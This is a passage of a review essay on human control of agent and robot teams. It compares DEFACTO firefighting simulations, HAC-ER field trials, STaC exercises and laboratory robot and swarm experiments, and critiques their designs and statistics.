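DEFACTO's developers showed the system to working firefighters, who evaluated it mainly as a training tool. Other research groups tested planning software with people who walked between staged emergencies and followed, or sometimes ignored, instructions. These field trials were closer to real emergency work than the volunteers' runs in DEFACTO, but they compared very few teams, and the teams usually differed in more than the amount of human control.

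### The 3D view

In the two tests described earlier, Schurr and colleagues found that people located a campus building about 12 seconds faster with DEFACTO's 3D view than with the flat map, and that most changed their engine assignments after seeing the scene in 3D.

The researchers used screenshots, so nobody had to steer through the virtual city to reach a useful viewpoint. A commander using the working system would have to steer, which could cancel much of the 12-second gain. Everyone in the test also knew what the campus buildings looked like, unlike a commander sent to an unfamiliar district. Schurr and colleagues acknowledged that earlier research on 3D displays was mixed. In one study, people learned a place less well by moving through a virtual copy than by studying a simple map. Another study suggested that virtual navigation can work if there are distinctive landmarks.

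Neither test measured how well a team fights fires. Finding buildings faster helps only if commanders spend much of their time looking for them, and DEFACTO's other screen already listed the fires that needed a decision. In the main experiment, volunteers using strategy H with 4 engines gave 115 orders on average, or one every 8 seconds if the count covers a single run and one every 23 seconds if it covers all three. A commander who took 17 seconds to find a building before each order could hardly keep up that pace, even with the better view.

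A more useful test would repeat the full runs with 6 engines, where two volunteers did badly, and give half of the commanders the 3D view. This would help show whether missing local information caused the drop in performance.

### Training in Los Angeles

Before DEFACTO, the Los Angeles fire service needed a large staff to train its commanders. According to *Computer Science Thesis Helps Train Firefighters* (2007), a news item from USC's Viterbi engineering school, a "B-team" of veteran firefighters sat in one room, made up a disaster and sent bulletins about it to trainees in another. The trainees looked at crude pictures, moved models around a map and decided where to send equipment. An exercise could occupy dozens of senior staff for hours. Because a B-team was hard to assemble, the organizers put as many trainees as possible into each session, and each trainee got little practice.

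DEFACTO's agents replaced the B-team, so one person or a small group could train without it. Trainees could compare their own response with one the agents proposed, and practice leaving some decisions to the agents.

The fire department's comments and the first training exercises, in 2006, led the group to rework parts of the system involving the display, the trainee's awareness of the situation, the difficulty of the exercises and the size of the emergencies. Difficulty and size are linked, given that some volunteers had done worse with 6 engines than with 4. An instructor could therefore make an exercise harder by giving the trainee more engines.

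The group ran the 2006 exercises to show that DEFACTO could give trainees useful feedback. That is a reasonable first goal for a training tool, but useful feedback does not show that trainees later command better. The department could test this by training half of a group of new commanders with DEFACTO and half with a B-team, then putting them all through the same exercise, with assessors who did not know how each person had trained. Even a good result would not show that agents and humans should share control at a real fire, because the difficulty of using a system well can be what makes it excellent practice.

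Officials praised DEFACTO as a tool for training and research. After a demonstration in November 2004, Gary Ackerman of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey called it the type of system his field wanted for studying the effects of terrorist attacks. Captain Michael Lewis of the Los Angeles County Fire Department said that training simulations must be realistic and imitate the communication problems at a fire, and that DEFACTO focused on both. In a published report that USC Viterbi quoted, Captain Ron Roemer said that the computer exercises were more controlled and that trainees could see sooner when they were heading for a mistake. These are informed opinions on whether the exercises felt realistic and useful, but none of the three officials was in a position to say whether a commander raised or lowered the number of buildings saved.

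USC Viterbi's article also reports findings that differ from the 2005 results. It says that people did better than small teams of agents and "barely better" than larger ones, because disagreements between the person and the agents ended in a compromise. In the published runs with 10 engines, for two of the three volunteers, the agents alone outperformed every strategy that involved the volunteer. Schurr may have been describing later runs, but the article gives no numbers. It also identifies the partner as both the county fire department and the LAFD, which is the city's separate department, so it is a poor record of who used the system and how much.

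### A planning agent for people on foot

Unlike DEFACTO's simulated fire engines, human crews have preferences. Researchers at Southampton, Nottingham and other universities encountered this problem when they tested a planning agent in AtomicOrchid, an outdoor game about a radioactive cloud. Players followed instructions on their phones and had to walk or run across a university campus to reach emergencies that existed only on a digital map.

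In *Human–agent collaboration for disaster response*, Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2015) compared the planning agent with a system in which people assigned all the tasks themselves. Commanders took on a more supervisory role when they had the agent. The researchers concluded that people who could request plans from the agent completed more tasks, and worked more efficiently, than people who relied only on one another.

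They also warned that this flexibility could lead to poor performance "if left unchecked." One way this could happen also appears in the DEFACTO run records. Suppose a medic is two minutes from an injured person when a commander requests a new plan, and the planner now sends the medic to the other side of the campus. The new plan may be slightly better in theory, but the medic has wasted the walk. A commander who requests new plans often enough could keep everyone moving while few people are rescued. The opposite mistake is to accept every plan without checking it, and the same group noticed that some operators relied too much on a planner for drones.

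The field trials on the campus also showed that players sometimes ignored the planner's instructions because it did not account for how tired they were, which tasks they liked or whom they wanted to work with. Even the plan the software ranked best could fail because two people did not want to carry it out. DEFACTO's simulator could not reveal this problem because its engines set off whenever they received an order.

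### When commanders approve each task

*A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) describes a new version of the planner as part of a larger system, HAC-ER, which also collected reports from the public and coordinated drones. The group used the same outdoor game to test the part that assigns tasks to people.

Each of the four trials had two players at headquarters and eight in the field, 40 participants in all. Most were students, and the headquarters players were researchers at the University of Nottingham who had half an hour of training. The players had 30 minutes to deal with 20 targets in an area 400 meters square. Each field player was a medic, firefighter, soldier or transporter, and different targets needed different combinations of roles. For example, an injured person needed a medic and a transporter.

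In two trials, the planner sent assignments directly to the field players. The headquarters players could watch on a map but intervene only by sending text messages to everyone. In the other two, the headquarters players had to approve each assignment before it went out, and they could edit the planner's suggestions or write their own.

| | Planner sends tasks directly | Commanders approve tasks |
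|---|---|---|
| Trials | 2 | 2 |
| Assignments sent to the field | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.003), and the researchers concluded that performance improves when people have more control over the software. There are several problems with comparing this result to DEFACTO's, which looks like the opposite.

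The most serious problem is that the planner changed as well. The first version made a new plan only after someone had rejected the old one, whereas the second allowed for refusals in advance. It worked out the best plan assuming everyone would cooperate, then what to propose instead if particular players refused, up to a fixed number of refusals. A pilot study compared both planners without the approval step. Players rejected plans 8 times with the old planner and never with the new one. They also completed 80% of the tasks in 17 minutes with the new planner, compared with 75% in 19 minutes with the old one. Better planning could therefore explain much of the improvement in acceptance, even if the commanders' approval added nothing.

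The new version also showed each player's task on the phone's map instead of only in text, which reduced confusion about where to go and whom to meet. Headquarters got a separate message channel for each task. Because these improvements were introduced at the same time as human approval, their effects cannot be separated in the trials.

The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence. They assume every assignment is independent, although the same eight people received all the assignments in a trial, so one reluctant player or one confusing meeting point could affect many of them. The comparison is really between two teams and two others, which is too few for a p-value of 0.003 to mean much.

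The percentages also make the gain look larger than it was in completed tasks. The commanders approved 39 of the planner's 45 assignments, and the 72% completion rate excludes the 6 they held back. Including those lowers the rate to 62%. In the trials without approval, players completed 23 tasks, including two that the planner had not assigned to them. The teams with approval completed 28. With 40 targets per version, that is a gain of five tasks, or two and a half per trial, which chance could easily produce.

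The trials provide some evidence that human approval is not always too slow. The teams whose commanders checked every assignment finished at least as many tasks as the others, so other improvements made up for any time lost to checking. The commanders could also draw on local knowledge, because a red signal flashed on their screen when a field player rejected a task.

Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues report in *HAC-ER* that they designed the system with Rescue Global, a disaster response charity, and tried it with more than 100 users. That total covers all parts of the system, and most of the users were not in the comparison of the two planners. The group evaluated the complete system through focus groups, in which disaster experts, academics and charity volunteers followed a mission based on the 2010 Haiti earthquake and gave their opinions.

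The experts raised practical objections that students playing a game were unlikely to think of. They said that an earthquake response takes days, not the hours assumed in HAC-ER, and that the system depended too heavily on mobile phone coverage. Some expected the agents to do more than they could, such as recognizing casualties automatically. The experts also kept their usual working habits, for instance recording every step on a paper map in case the computers failed. They cared much less about earning points than the non-experts did. These reactions suggest that students' results may not carry over to professionals, who would have their own priorities and might trust the software differently.

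### Software against radios

Coordinators, a US military research program, produced the most direct contest between a conventional command team and a team with planning software. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built one of the competing systems. *Human-Guided Real-Time Multi-Agent Coordination in Dynamic Uncertain Domains*, by Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues, describes exercises in Rome, New York, and in a park in Herndon, Virginia. Independent evaluators chose the scenarios and ran the exercises.

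Each team had eight people in the field and two commanders at a base. They earned points by rescuing pretend casualties and repairing gas, power and water stations. The rules required coordination, because someone had to turn off the gas and power before anyone could survey a site, and loading a critically injured person usually took two people. Vehicles broke down, roads closed and team members became "injured" during the exercise. Noisy radios and the weather caused further problems that the evaluators had not planned.

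Maheswaran, Szekely and Sanchez reported the results of the three 90-minute scenarios in Herndon in *Automated Adaptation of Strategic Guidance in Multiagent Coordination*. One team used only radios, a second carried tablet computers running the institute's software, STaC, and a third used software from another group. The teams trained for a week, including three days of full practice, and a retired Marine commander coached the radio team. The STaC team beat the radio team by 26%, 26% and 24%. The third team scored below the radio team every time, so using software agents was not an advantage in itself.

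STaC divided the work between people and software differently from DEFACTO. Before the exercise, people wrote a strategy that grouped the team into subteams and gave each one a list of places and jobs, with limits. For example, they could assign two team members to rescue two critical casualties each before helping anyone else, or have a subteam switch from repairs to rescuing casualties for the last 10 minutes. During the exercise, the software turned this strategy into individual instructions in four steps.

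1. As people reported what they found at a site, the software worked out which skills the remaining jobs there required.
2. It looked for the smallest group of people present whose skills covered those jobs. If several groups were equally small, it kept the one with the most common skills, so that specialists were free to leave.
3. It released everyone else to go to the next place on their list.
4. It told those who stayed which job to do, and repeated the process as jobs finished or failed.

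For example, if a gas specialist reached a damaged station first and could make all the repairs alone, a second person on the way there could skip it and start rescuing casualties. On the radio team, a commander had to notice this and pass it on.

The radio team's commanders often had several calls at once, so they put people on hold, and they sometimes sent people to sites where nobody needed them. In simulations, Maheswaran and colleagues gave STaC much simpler strategies than the radio team's, and several would have matched or beaten the radio team's score in the first two scenarios. The radio team apparently had good plans but scored lower because it could not carry them out fast enough. In the third scenario, which had more casualties with urgent deadlines, none of the simple strategies would have won.

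The quality of the software also mattered, especially in the third scenario. In simulations by Maheswaran and colleagues, the complete version scored 5.8%, 8.4% and 24.8% higher in the three scenarios than a version with cruder rules for repairs and rescues. If the same differences had held in the field, the cruder version would have scored about 19% and 16% higher than the radio team in the first two scenarios, but level with it in the third.

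In the earlier exercises in Rome, the institute's team lost two of three scenarios to the radio team. Its users could give the software only one list of sites for the whole team, and could not define subteams or limit the work at each site. After watching how the radio team planned, the researchers let users specify much more. The institute's team then won in Herndon with more human guidance than in Rome, although people gave that guidance before the exercise started. This fits the group's 2004 finding at USC, described earlier, that people are better at setting a team's general approach than at making its detailed decisions.

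The improvement from Rome to Herndon has other possible causes, including a different site, different scenarios and more time to develop the software. At Herndon, only one team used each method, so the STaC team could have won all three scenarios because its members were fitter or more capable. Repeated wins by the same team do little to rule this out. Swapping the equipment between the two teams for some scenarios would have helped separate the effect of the method from that of the team.

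Before each exercise, the STaC team could also run detailed 20-minute simulations of its strategy and correct the weak points. The researchers seem to have helped write the strategies, since they describe leaving out tasks that "we deemed not worthwhile." Part of the 24% to 26% lead may therefore come from better preparation rather than faster instructions.

Maheswaran and colleagues argued that a person making plans during the exercises would have become a bottleneck. The radio commanders' difficulties make this plausible, but the program did not test a team in which commanders approved the software's instructions, as commanders did in HAC-ER. Commanders on the STaC team could watch the strategy unfold on their screens but could not yet change it through the software. Maheswaran and colleagues suggested borrowing from DEFACTO and consulting a person when a decision is critical and there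 is time to intervene.

Workload may explain why human approval seemed manageable in HAC-ER but risky in Herndon. The HAC-ER planner and commanders created 50 assignments in an hour of play, or one every 72 seconds, and two people shared the checking. The Herndon scenarios contained more than 400 actions, too many for a team to finish in 90 minutes. If a team completed half of them, someone would have had to approve an action every 27 seconds while also answering the radio. Running HAC-ER with 16 or 32 people in the field and the same planner and screens, with and without the approval step, would show whether two commanders can still keep up.

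## Laboratory experiments with other simulated teams

In a laboratory, researchers can give different teams the same task and change little except the amount of human control. Several groups did this with robots, most of them simulated, in the decade after the DEFACTO experiment. People usually helped these teams, even in an experiment that used DEFACTO's coordination software. The exceptions mostly involved people who intervened too often or in too much detail.

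### Three search robots

In *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR* (urban search and rescue), Wang and Lewis asked 14 people to use three simulated wheeled robots to find victims in a damaged building. The robots ran on Machinetta, the proxy software that also ran DEFACTO's fire engines. The simulator was far more realistic than DEFACTO's, reproducing the robots' camera pictures and laser measurements and letting robots get stuck on debris. Each of the two test buildings held 14 victims, along with mirrors, curtains and wire grids that made the victims harder to see.

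After 10 minutes of training, each participant searched for 20 minutes in each of two modes. In manual mode, a robot went only where the participant sent it. In mixed mode, the robots explored by themselves, each heading for the nearest unexplored area that no other robot planned to search. The participant could take over any robot at any time, and it went back to exploring after carrying out the command. Wang and Lewis also ran the robots 16 times in each building with nobody in control.

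| | Area explored | Victims found |
|---|---|---|
| Robots alone | More than manual | Fewest (median 5) |
| Manual | Least | More than the robots alone |
| Mixed | More than manual, about the same as the robots alone | Most, with an uncertain lead over manual (p = 0.088) |

Both human modes had a large and statistically significant advantage over the robots alone, but this result depends on how the robots were scored. Because the robots could not recognize victims, Wang and Lewis counted a victim as found by the robots alone if it was on camera for at least two seconds and filled at least a ninth of the small preview picture. A looser rule would have raised the robots' score without any change in their behavior. Software that recognizes people in camera images is now common, so the same experiment today could give a different result. The scoring rule does not affect the comparison between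 mixed and manual control, because a person identified the victims in both.

Unlike DEFACTO's volunteers, Wang and Lewis's participants had not lowered performance. Wang and Lewis suggested that DEFACTO's firefighting plans, with their many connected activities and shared resources, were too difficult for a person to follow. A search is easier to divide, since the robots can drive while the person looks.

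The rules for passing control also differed, which may matter as much as the difference in task. In DEFACTO, a fire on the volunteer's list waited until the volunteer acted. Wang and Lewis's robots never waited for permission in mixed mode, so a distracted participant reduced the team's performance only slightly. Running DEFACTO with a rule that returned neglected fires to the agents would help show whether the task or the control rule was responsible.

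Participants who switched their attention between robots more often found more victims. Switching rate accounted for 54% of the variation between people in mixed mode and 37% in manual mode. In DEFACTO's run records, frequent task changes accompanied poor results, but there the engines themselves changed tasks and lost time driving, whereas in this experiment the person looked at another robot while the first one carried on. Skill could also explain the correlation, since someone quick with the controls will switch more and find more victims.

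Autonomy had worse results in earlier experiments that Wang and Lewis reviewed, which used teams of two to four robots that did not cooperate. Giving those robots more autonomy reduced the person's workload but also lowered performance, because the software did the job worse than the person did.

### Assembly robots that ask for help

*Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, by Simmons, Singh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, describes three real robots that built a square frame from four beams and four connecting nodes. The Roving Eye tracked the parts with cameras, the Crane held each node still, and the Mobile Manipulator fitted the beams. The researchers had space construction in mind, where a few people would supervise many robots from a distance.

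The experiments used a form of adjustable autonomy called "sliding autonomy." Each task had an action part and a monitoring part, and a person could take over either one. For example, a robot might push a beam into place while the person judged whether it had locked.

The software kept records of how often the robots and the operator had succeeded at each task and how long they took. It used these records to decide whether a robot should try again or ask for help. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot has a 60% chance of fitting a beam in 40 seconds. A failed attempt takes 60 seconds, and the operator takes 90 seconds to fit the beam.

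- If the robot tries first and the operator takes over after a failure, the expected time is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (60 + 90) = 84 seconds, so the robot should try.
- If it fails, its chance on a second attempt might be only 30%. The expected time for another attempt is then 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × (60 + 90) = 117 seconds, so it should ask the operator instead.

This method updates its estimates as the operator works and keeps separate estimates for each task, which avoids a weakness of the short test that Schurr and colleagues proposed for commanders. However, it does not account for how busy the operator is, so several robots could ask the same person for help at once and then wait in line.

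The group compared four arrangements: the robots alone, an operator driving the robots by remote control, an operator who helped only when asked, and an operator who watched constantly and could step in. The robots alone completed 75% of their assemblies. Remote control raised this to 96%, but the two operators averaged 729 and 911 seconds per assembly, compared with 437 to 492 seconds when the robots did some or all of the work themselves. Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, reported that the shared arrangements were nearly as fast as the robots alone and nearly as reliable as remote control, with less mental work for the operator.

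Reliability depended on the robots detecting that something had gone wrong. With one of the operators, the team that asked for help succeeded no more often than the robots alone. An operator who watches constantly can catch failures that the robots miss, but Simmons and colleagues found that results differed only slightly between watching and waiting to be asked. Workload was much lower for an operator who could wait.

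The operators were two members of the project. The researchers had planned to use newcomers, but after 14 hours of training the newcomers were still three times slower than the experts. DEFACTO's volunteers had only two hours of training, so the assembly results are weak evidence about people with that level of experience. The gain in reliability is also uncertain. The robots alone succeeded in 18 of 24 runs and the remotely controlled robots in 23 of 24. If the two were equally reliable, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

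Whether the extra reliability of remote control is worth the extra time depends on the consequences of a failure. If a failure only meant starting the assembly again, the robots alone would need at most about 656 seconds per finished assembly, and remote control would need at least 759. On the Moon, where a failure might damage a beam that nobody can replace, the slower method could easily be better.

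### Two hundred searchers

One mistaken order matters less in a large team. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, had people supervise 200 simulated searchers looking for five hikers lost in the wilderness. Ten belongings lay near each hiker as clues, and hundreds of unrelated objects lay elsewhere. The searchers sent in pictures of what they found, and the supervisor kept or rejected each one. When the supervisor confirmed a clue, searchers could switch from a wide sweep, spaced 30 meters apart, to a detailed sweep, spaced 6 meters apart.

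The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the searchers chose where to look, and the supervisor only classified pictures. In the second, the supervisor chose how much freedom the searchers had and could assign them to areas, but searchers waited for new orders after finishing an assignment. In the third, the supervisor could redirect any searcher, but searchers without orders chose an area themselves. The researchers ran two experiments, and the table gives the results of the second, which had 18 participants.

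| | Searchers chose | Supervisor chose | Both could choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Lowest | Second | Highest (about 57%) |
| Missing people found | Fewest | Most (tied) | Most (tied) |
| Area covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Time searchers stood idle | None | 18% | None |
| Time steps to classify a picture | 163 | 923 | 550 |

The probability of success, a measure from real search and rescue, is the chance that a missing person is in an area multiplied by the chance that the searchers would notice someone there. Searchers who chose for themselves covered the most ground but spent too little time in the promising places. Supervisors concentrated the search. When both could choose, the supervisor dealt with one area while the rest of the team kept moving.

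The supervisors also often sent searchers to a distant area when unassigned ones were closer. A few wasted trips made little difference with 200 searchers, but the same mistake could do more harm in a team of six fire engines, where sending one across the city takes away a sixth of the team.

The first experiment, with 12 people, did not show the same advantage for human control. Experts in wilderness search supplied the chances of noticing an object, and the three arrangements did not differ significantly in the number of people found or the probability of success. Hardin and Goodrich slowed the searchers in the second experiment and halved their chances of noticing things. They acknowledged that these settings were less realistic and said they made human input more important. A supervisor's judgment therefore mattered most when a quick sweep was likely to miss people, and most searchers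 can be left to search on their own if they are good enough at it.

Neither experiment included a team without a human, because every arrangement needed a person to classify the pictures. The results therefore show how different ways of using a supervisor compare, but not whether the team would do better without one.

### How many robots one person can manage

Researchers estimate the number of robots one person can manage, known as the fan-out, from two times. The neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time is how long the person needs to give it new instructions. In the simplest version:

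Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot can work alone for 50 seconds and takes 10 seconds to instruct, one person can manage 60/10 = 6 robots by instructing the other five while the first works. If the person also needs 5 seconds to work out what each robot has been doing, the interaction time rises to 15 seconds and the number of robots one person can manage (the fan-out) falls to 65/15, or about 4.

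Real robots rarely need help in such a convenient order, so some have to wait. Hardin and Goodrich pointed out that the fan-out can be very small if robots stop while they wait, but that one person can manage many more if they can keep working, even less effectively. Published estimates vary accordingly, from robots that each need two or three operators to systems in which one operator handles 12 to 16.

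Fan-out is similar to the ceiling B in Schurr and colleagues' model, which limits the number of engines a commander can use effectively. Both treat the limit as a fixed number for a given person and system. An experiment in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) suggests that people can partly overcome this limit. The researchers measured how performance changed when a person attended to a robot or neglected it, and used the measurements to predict how quickly a person could guide three robots to a series of goals. In the most complicated maze, the 23 participants did better than predicted when they had to steer at least two of the robots by hand.

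Participants did so by changing their approach. The prediction was based on a person attending to each robot in turn and taking it to its own goal. When that became too much work, participants spread the robots around the maze, guided whichever one was near a goal and ignored goals that were far from any robot. A fire commander could do something similar by stationing engines in different districts and giving up on fires far from any engine. A test with four engines would not reveal this ability if the commander changed approach only under a heavier load.

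Another experiment tested what happens when the person is away. Eleven participants directed three robots that had to catch three opponents, with two robots needed for each catch. At random intervals, a game of Tetris interrupted the task, and the participant could neither see nor control the robots. Robots that automatically wandered when idle and followed any opponent they met tended to do better than robots that waited for orders. In one version, the participant could move the whole team at once, but the robots stopped when they arrived. The few people who used this command did well while they were watching and badly during the interruptions.

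People can also be slower to notice a problem with a robot that needs little attention. In a third experiment, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. When the robot could follow a series of points by itself, they took longer to notice that it had stopped than when they drove it directly. Adding a sound and a flashing icon removed the difference. DEFACTO's task list gave the volunteers similar notice, but a list helps only if the person looks at it and has time to deal with the tasks.

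Fan-out measures whether a person has time to attend to every robot. Researchers who use it usually assume that a robot performs better when it gets attention, but Wang and Lewis cited DEFACTO as evidence that this may be false for cooperating teams doing complicated work. A commander might have time to direct ten engines and still lower the team's performance by directing them.

### What to ask a person, and how often

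The fourth experiment by Goodrich and colleagues examined which kind of decision a person should make. Thirty participants planned routes for three robots that had to cross dangerous ground and reach their targets together or in a set order. One display let participants change a robot's path on a map, while the software adjusted the other robots to keep the timing right. The other displays let them choose arrival times or acceptable levels of risk, while the software planned the paths.

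Participants who edited paths found the task harder and produced riskier plans. They were quicker only when the researchers had put part of the ground off limits, a restriction that is easy to see on a map. This agrees with USC's 2004 finding that people are often no better than agents at detailed decisions. DEFACTO's volunteers did work that was much closer to editing paths than to choosing an acceptable level of risk.

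Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave a person a more general role in a simulated military mission. A team of unmanned vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. The operator identified targets, approved every weapon launch and chose which tasks to include in the overall plan. The vehicles divided these tasks among themselves.

The vehicles divided tasks by bidding, as Cummings, How and colleagues explained in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. Each vehicle bid on the tasks it selected, and its bid was the amount that the task would add to the value of its plan. The vehicles then compared bids, and the highest bidder took the task. Bidding compares the vehicles before assigning a task, whereas DEFACTO's tokens stopped at the first suitable engine, so bidding leaves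 fewer poor choices for a person to correct.

With human guidance, the team's performance improved by up to 50%, though this was the best result and the average gain was presumably smaller. Tasks that needed fast and precise calculation did not improve significantly. The search software's design suggests why people could help so much with other tasks. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so a vehicle planned only four points ahead. It could pick a good path nearby and never reach a large unsearched area further away. The operator could see that area on the map and create a task there, and the software would choose which vehicle to send.

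An experiment with the same system also found that a helpful operator can be consulted too often. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, had the software prompt the operator to consider a new plan at intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid replanning raised the operator's workload and lowered the team's performance.

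The vehicles kept following the last approved plan while the operator considered a new one, so the harm must have come from something other than idle vehicles. Perhaps operators who compared schedules every 30 seconds had less time to identify targets. Cummings and colleagues also found that operators who ignored the prompts and imposed new plans at other times tended to perform poorly. People who cooperated with the software did better, and those with video game experience tended to cooperate more. It is hard to tell whether cooperation improved the results or more capable operators found it easier to cooperate.

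A natural remedy is to let operators choose their own interval. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial they could set from 1 to 360 seconds or turn off. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, with the dial starting at 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third.

| Starting interval | Average interval over the session | Median interval over the session | People who never changed it |
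|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 65 seconds | 30 seconds | 12 of 29 |
| 45 seconds | 70 seconds | 45 seconds | 13 of 29 |
| 120 seconds | 102 seconds | 93 seconds | 8 of 29 |

Operators could change the interval between prompts, but sessions that started with frequent prompts still had significantly worse results, apparently because operators stayed close to the interval the designer had set. They were most likely to change the longest interval, and on average they shortened it, even though less frequent prompts gave better results.

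The MIT operators had much less to do than DEFACTO's volunteers, who gave at least one order every 23 seconds on average with 4 engines under strategy H. If approving a plan every 30 seconds was too much for them, it is unsurprising that assigning individual engines more often than that caused trouble.

### Orders that come too early

A person can also lower a team's performance by giving a correct order before the team has finished responding to the last one. Swarm robotics researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence." A swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbors, without a leader.

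In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people each directed a simulated swarm of 40 robots. The swarm had to find 40 targets in an area 100 meters square. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at the same time, so a scattered swarm was of little use.

The operator could tell all the robots to head in the same direction, but each robot had a faulty sense of direction and interpreted the order differently. To correct this, each robot checked every two seconds how its neighbors within 4 meters were moving and turned to the average of their headings and its own. The errors gradually canceled out.

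Suppose the operator orders four robots to go north. They stand in a line, and each can sense only the robots next to it. The robots set off at these angles, where positive numbers are east of north and negative numbers are west.

| Time after the order | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60° | 0° | 0° | −60° |
| 2 seconds | 30° | 20° | −20° | −30° |
| 4 seconds | 25° | 10° | −10° | −25° |
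| 6 seconds | 17.5° | 8.3° | −8.3° | −17.5° |

At first the outer robots are moving apart at an angle of 120°. After six seconds the angle is down to 35° and still falling. If the operator now orders the swarm northeast, every robot makes a new error, and the averaging has to start again. Even if the new direction is right, the robots spread out further before they agree on it. Several such orders in a row can split the swarm into groups too far apart to sense one another.

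A second order made the robots stay 1.5 to 3 meters from their neighbors. It held the swarm together, but participants could also give it too early. Robots move in many directions while adjusting their spacing, so the averaging becomes less accurate if they do this before agreeing on a heading. Participants who gave this order most often had a better-connected swarm, but it strayed further from the intended direction. Those who gave it least often got better agreement on direction but covered less ground. Both groups found about the same number of targets.

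Each participant directed the swarm under three conditions. In one, orders took effect at once. In another, every order took 10 seconds to arrive, and the picture on the screen was 10 seconds old. The third had the same delays, but the screen also showed where each robot was likely to be by the time an order could take visible effect. Connectivity in the table measures how closely the robots are linked, and it is zero if the swarm has split.

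| | Orders given | Connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predicted positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

Delay made people wait longer between orders, which helped the swarm hold together. Walker and colleagues took this as evidence of neglect benevolence. The experiment is good evidence that waiting helps a swarm stay connected, but it does not show that waiting helped the swarm find more targets, which was its task. The condition with the most orders had the highest average number of targets found. Some of the additional orders probably achieved little, though, because people who saw predicted positions on the screen gave about a third fewer orders and found almost as many targets.

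Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues later defined the idea formally in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014). They proved that it occurs in a class of linear systems (systems in which the effects of separate inputs add up) and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to give an order.

A load hanging from a crane is an example of how this can happen. Suppose the operator wants to move the load 2 meters, and the load takes 6 seconds to swing back and forth. If the crane quickly moves the full 2 meters, the load swings past the target and keeps swinging between 0 and 4 meters until friction slows it. If the crane first moves only 1 meter, the load swings out to 2 meters and stops there for an instant after 3 seconds. Moving the crane the second meter at that instant, instead of immediately, puts it directly above the load, which then hangs still.

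People can learn this kind of timing to some extent. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had people change the shape of a swarm and compared their timing with the calculated best. Participants learned to come close to the best timing, and displays that showed how closely the robots agreed could help. In DEFACTO, a similar display might have shown which engines were still driving to a fire, so that the commander could leave them alone until they arrived.

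In *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2013), robots searched for targets either by spreading out automatically or by going to points that a person chose. In places with many obstacles and narrow passages, some human influence was necessary, but beyond a certain amount, more of it made performance worse. This is the closest parallel to DEFACTO among these experiments, because a person's involvement could help or hinder the same team depending on the amount.

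Delaying a new order carries a risk in a fire that it did not carry in Walker and colleagues' 2012 experiment, where the targets did not move. An engine left alone may complete its task sooner, but the fire the commander wanted it to fight may spread in the meantime. The best time for a new order depends on both effects, and a commander who always waited would make different mistakes.

### What decided the results

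The table sorts the main experiments by the most likely reason for their results.

| Deciding factor | Experiment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Relative skill | Wang and Lewis | People recognized victims and the robots could not |
| Relative skill | Heger and Singh | Expert operators dealt with failures that stopped the robots |
| Relative skill | Cummings and colleagues, human guidance | People could direct vehicles to areas beyond the software's short planning range |
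| Relative skill | Goodrich and colleagues, route planning | The software chose safer paths than people did |
| Relative skill and delay | Hardin and Goodrich | Supervisors chose better areas, but searchers stood idle if they had to wait for orders |
| Interference | Walker and colleagues, 40-robot swarm | New orders disrupted the swarm before it had settled |
| Interference and overload | Cummings and colleagues, frequent prompts | Rapid replanning added work and disrupted the vehicles' plans |

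Where people clearly helped, they usually did something the software could not do, such as recognizing a victim. In DEFACTO, the volunteers assigned engines to fires, which the agents could already do. The volunteers therefore had less to add, and every order they gave could conflict with an agent's decision. This supports interference as an explanation for the drop at 6 engines, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from different tasks.

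The table omits team size because these experiments did not test it. Wang and Lewis always used 3 robots, Hardin and Goodrich 200, and Walker and colleagues 40 in their 2012 experiment. Comparing the three would be misleading because the tasks and the people's roles were so different. These experiments therefore neither support nor contradict DEFACTO's finding that a mixed team can do worse with two more engines. Wang and Lewis's experiment would be a good basis for testing that finding, because it already includes robots working alone and uses the same coordination software as DEFACTO. Repeating it with 3, 6 and 12 robots, in a building large enough to keep them all busy, would show whether a person's contribution shrinks or turns negative as the team grows.

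## Pooled results from studies of people working with AI

Most of the laboratory experiments on robot and agent teams tested a few dozen people or fewer, and each used its own task and software. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments by converting them to a common scale and averaging them, with more weight given to the more precise results. Researchers can also compare groups of experiments, for instance to see whether people and software do better together on some kinds of task than on others. Pooling reduces the influence of chance, but it cannot correct a weakness that most of the experiments share.

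### Beating the human and beating the better party

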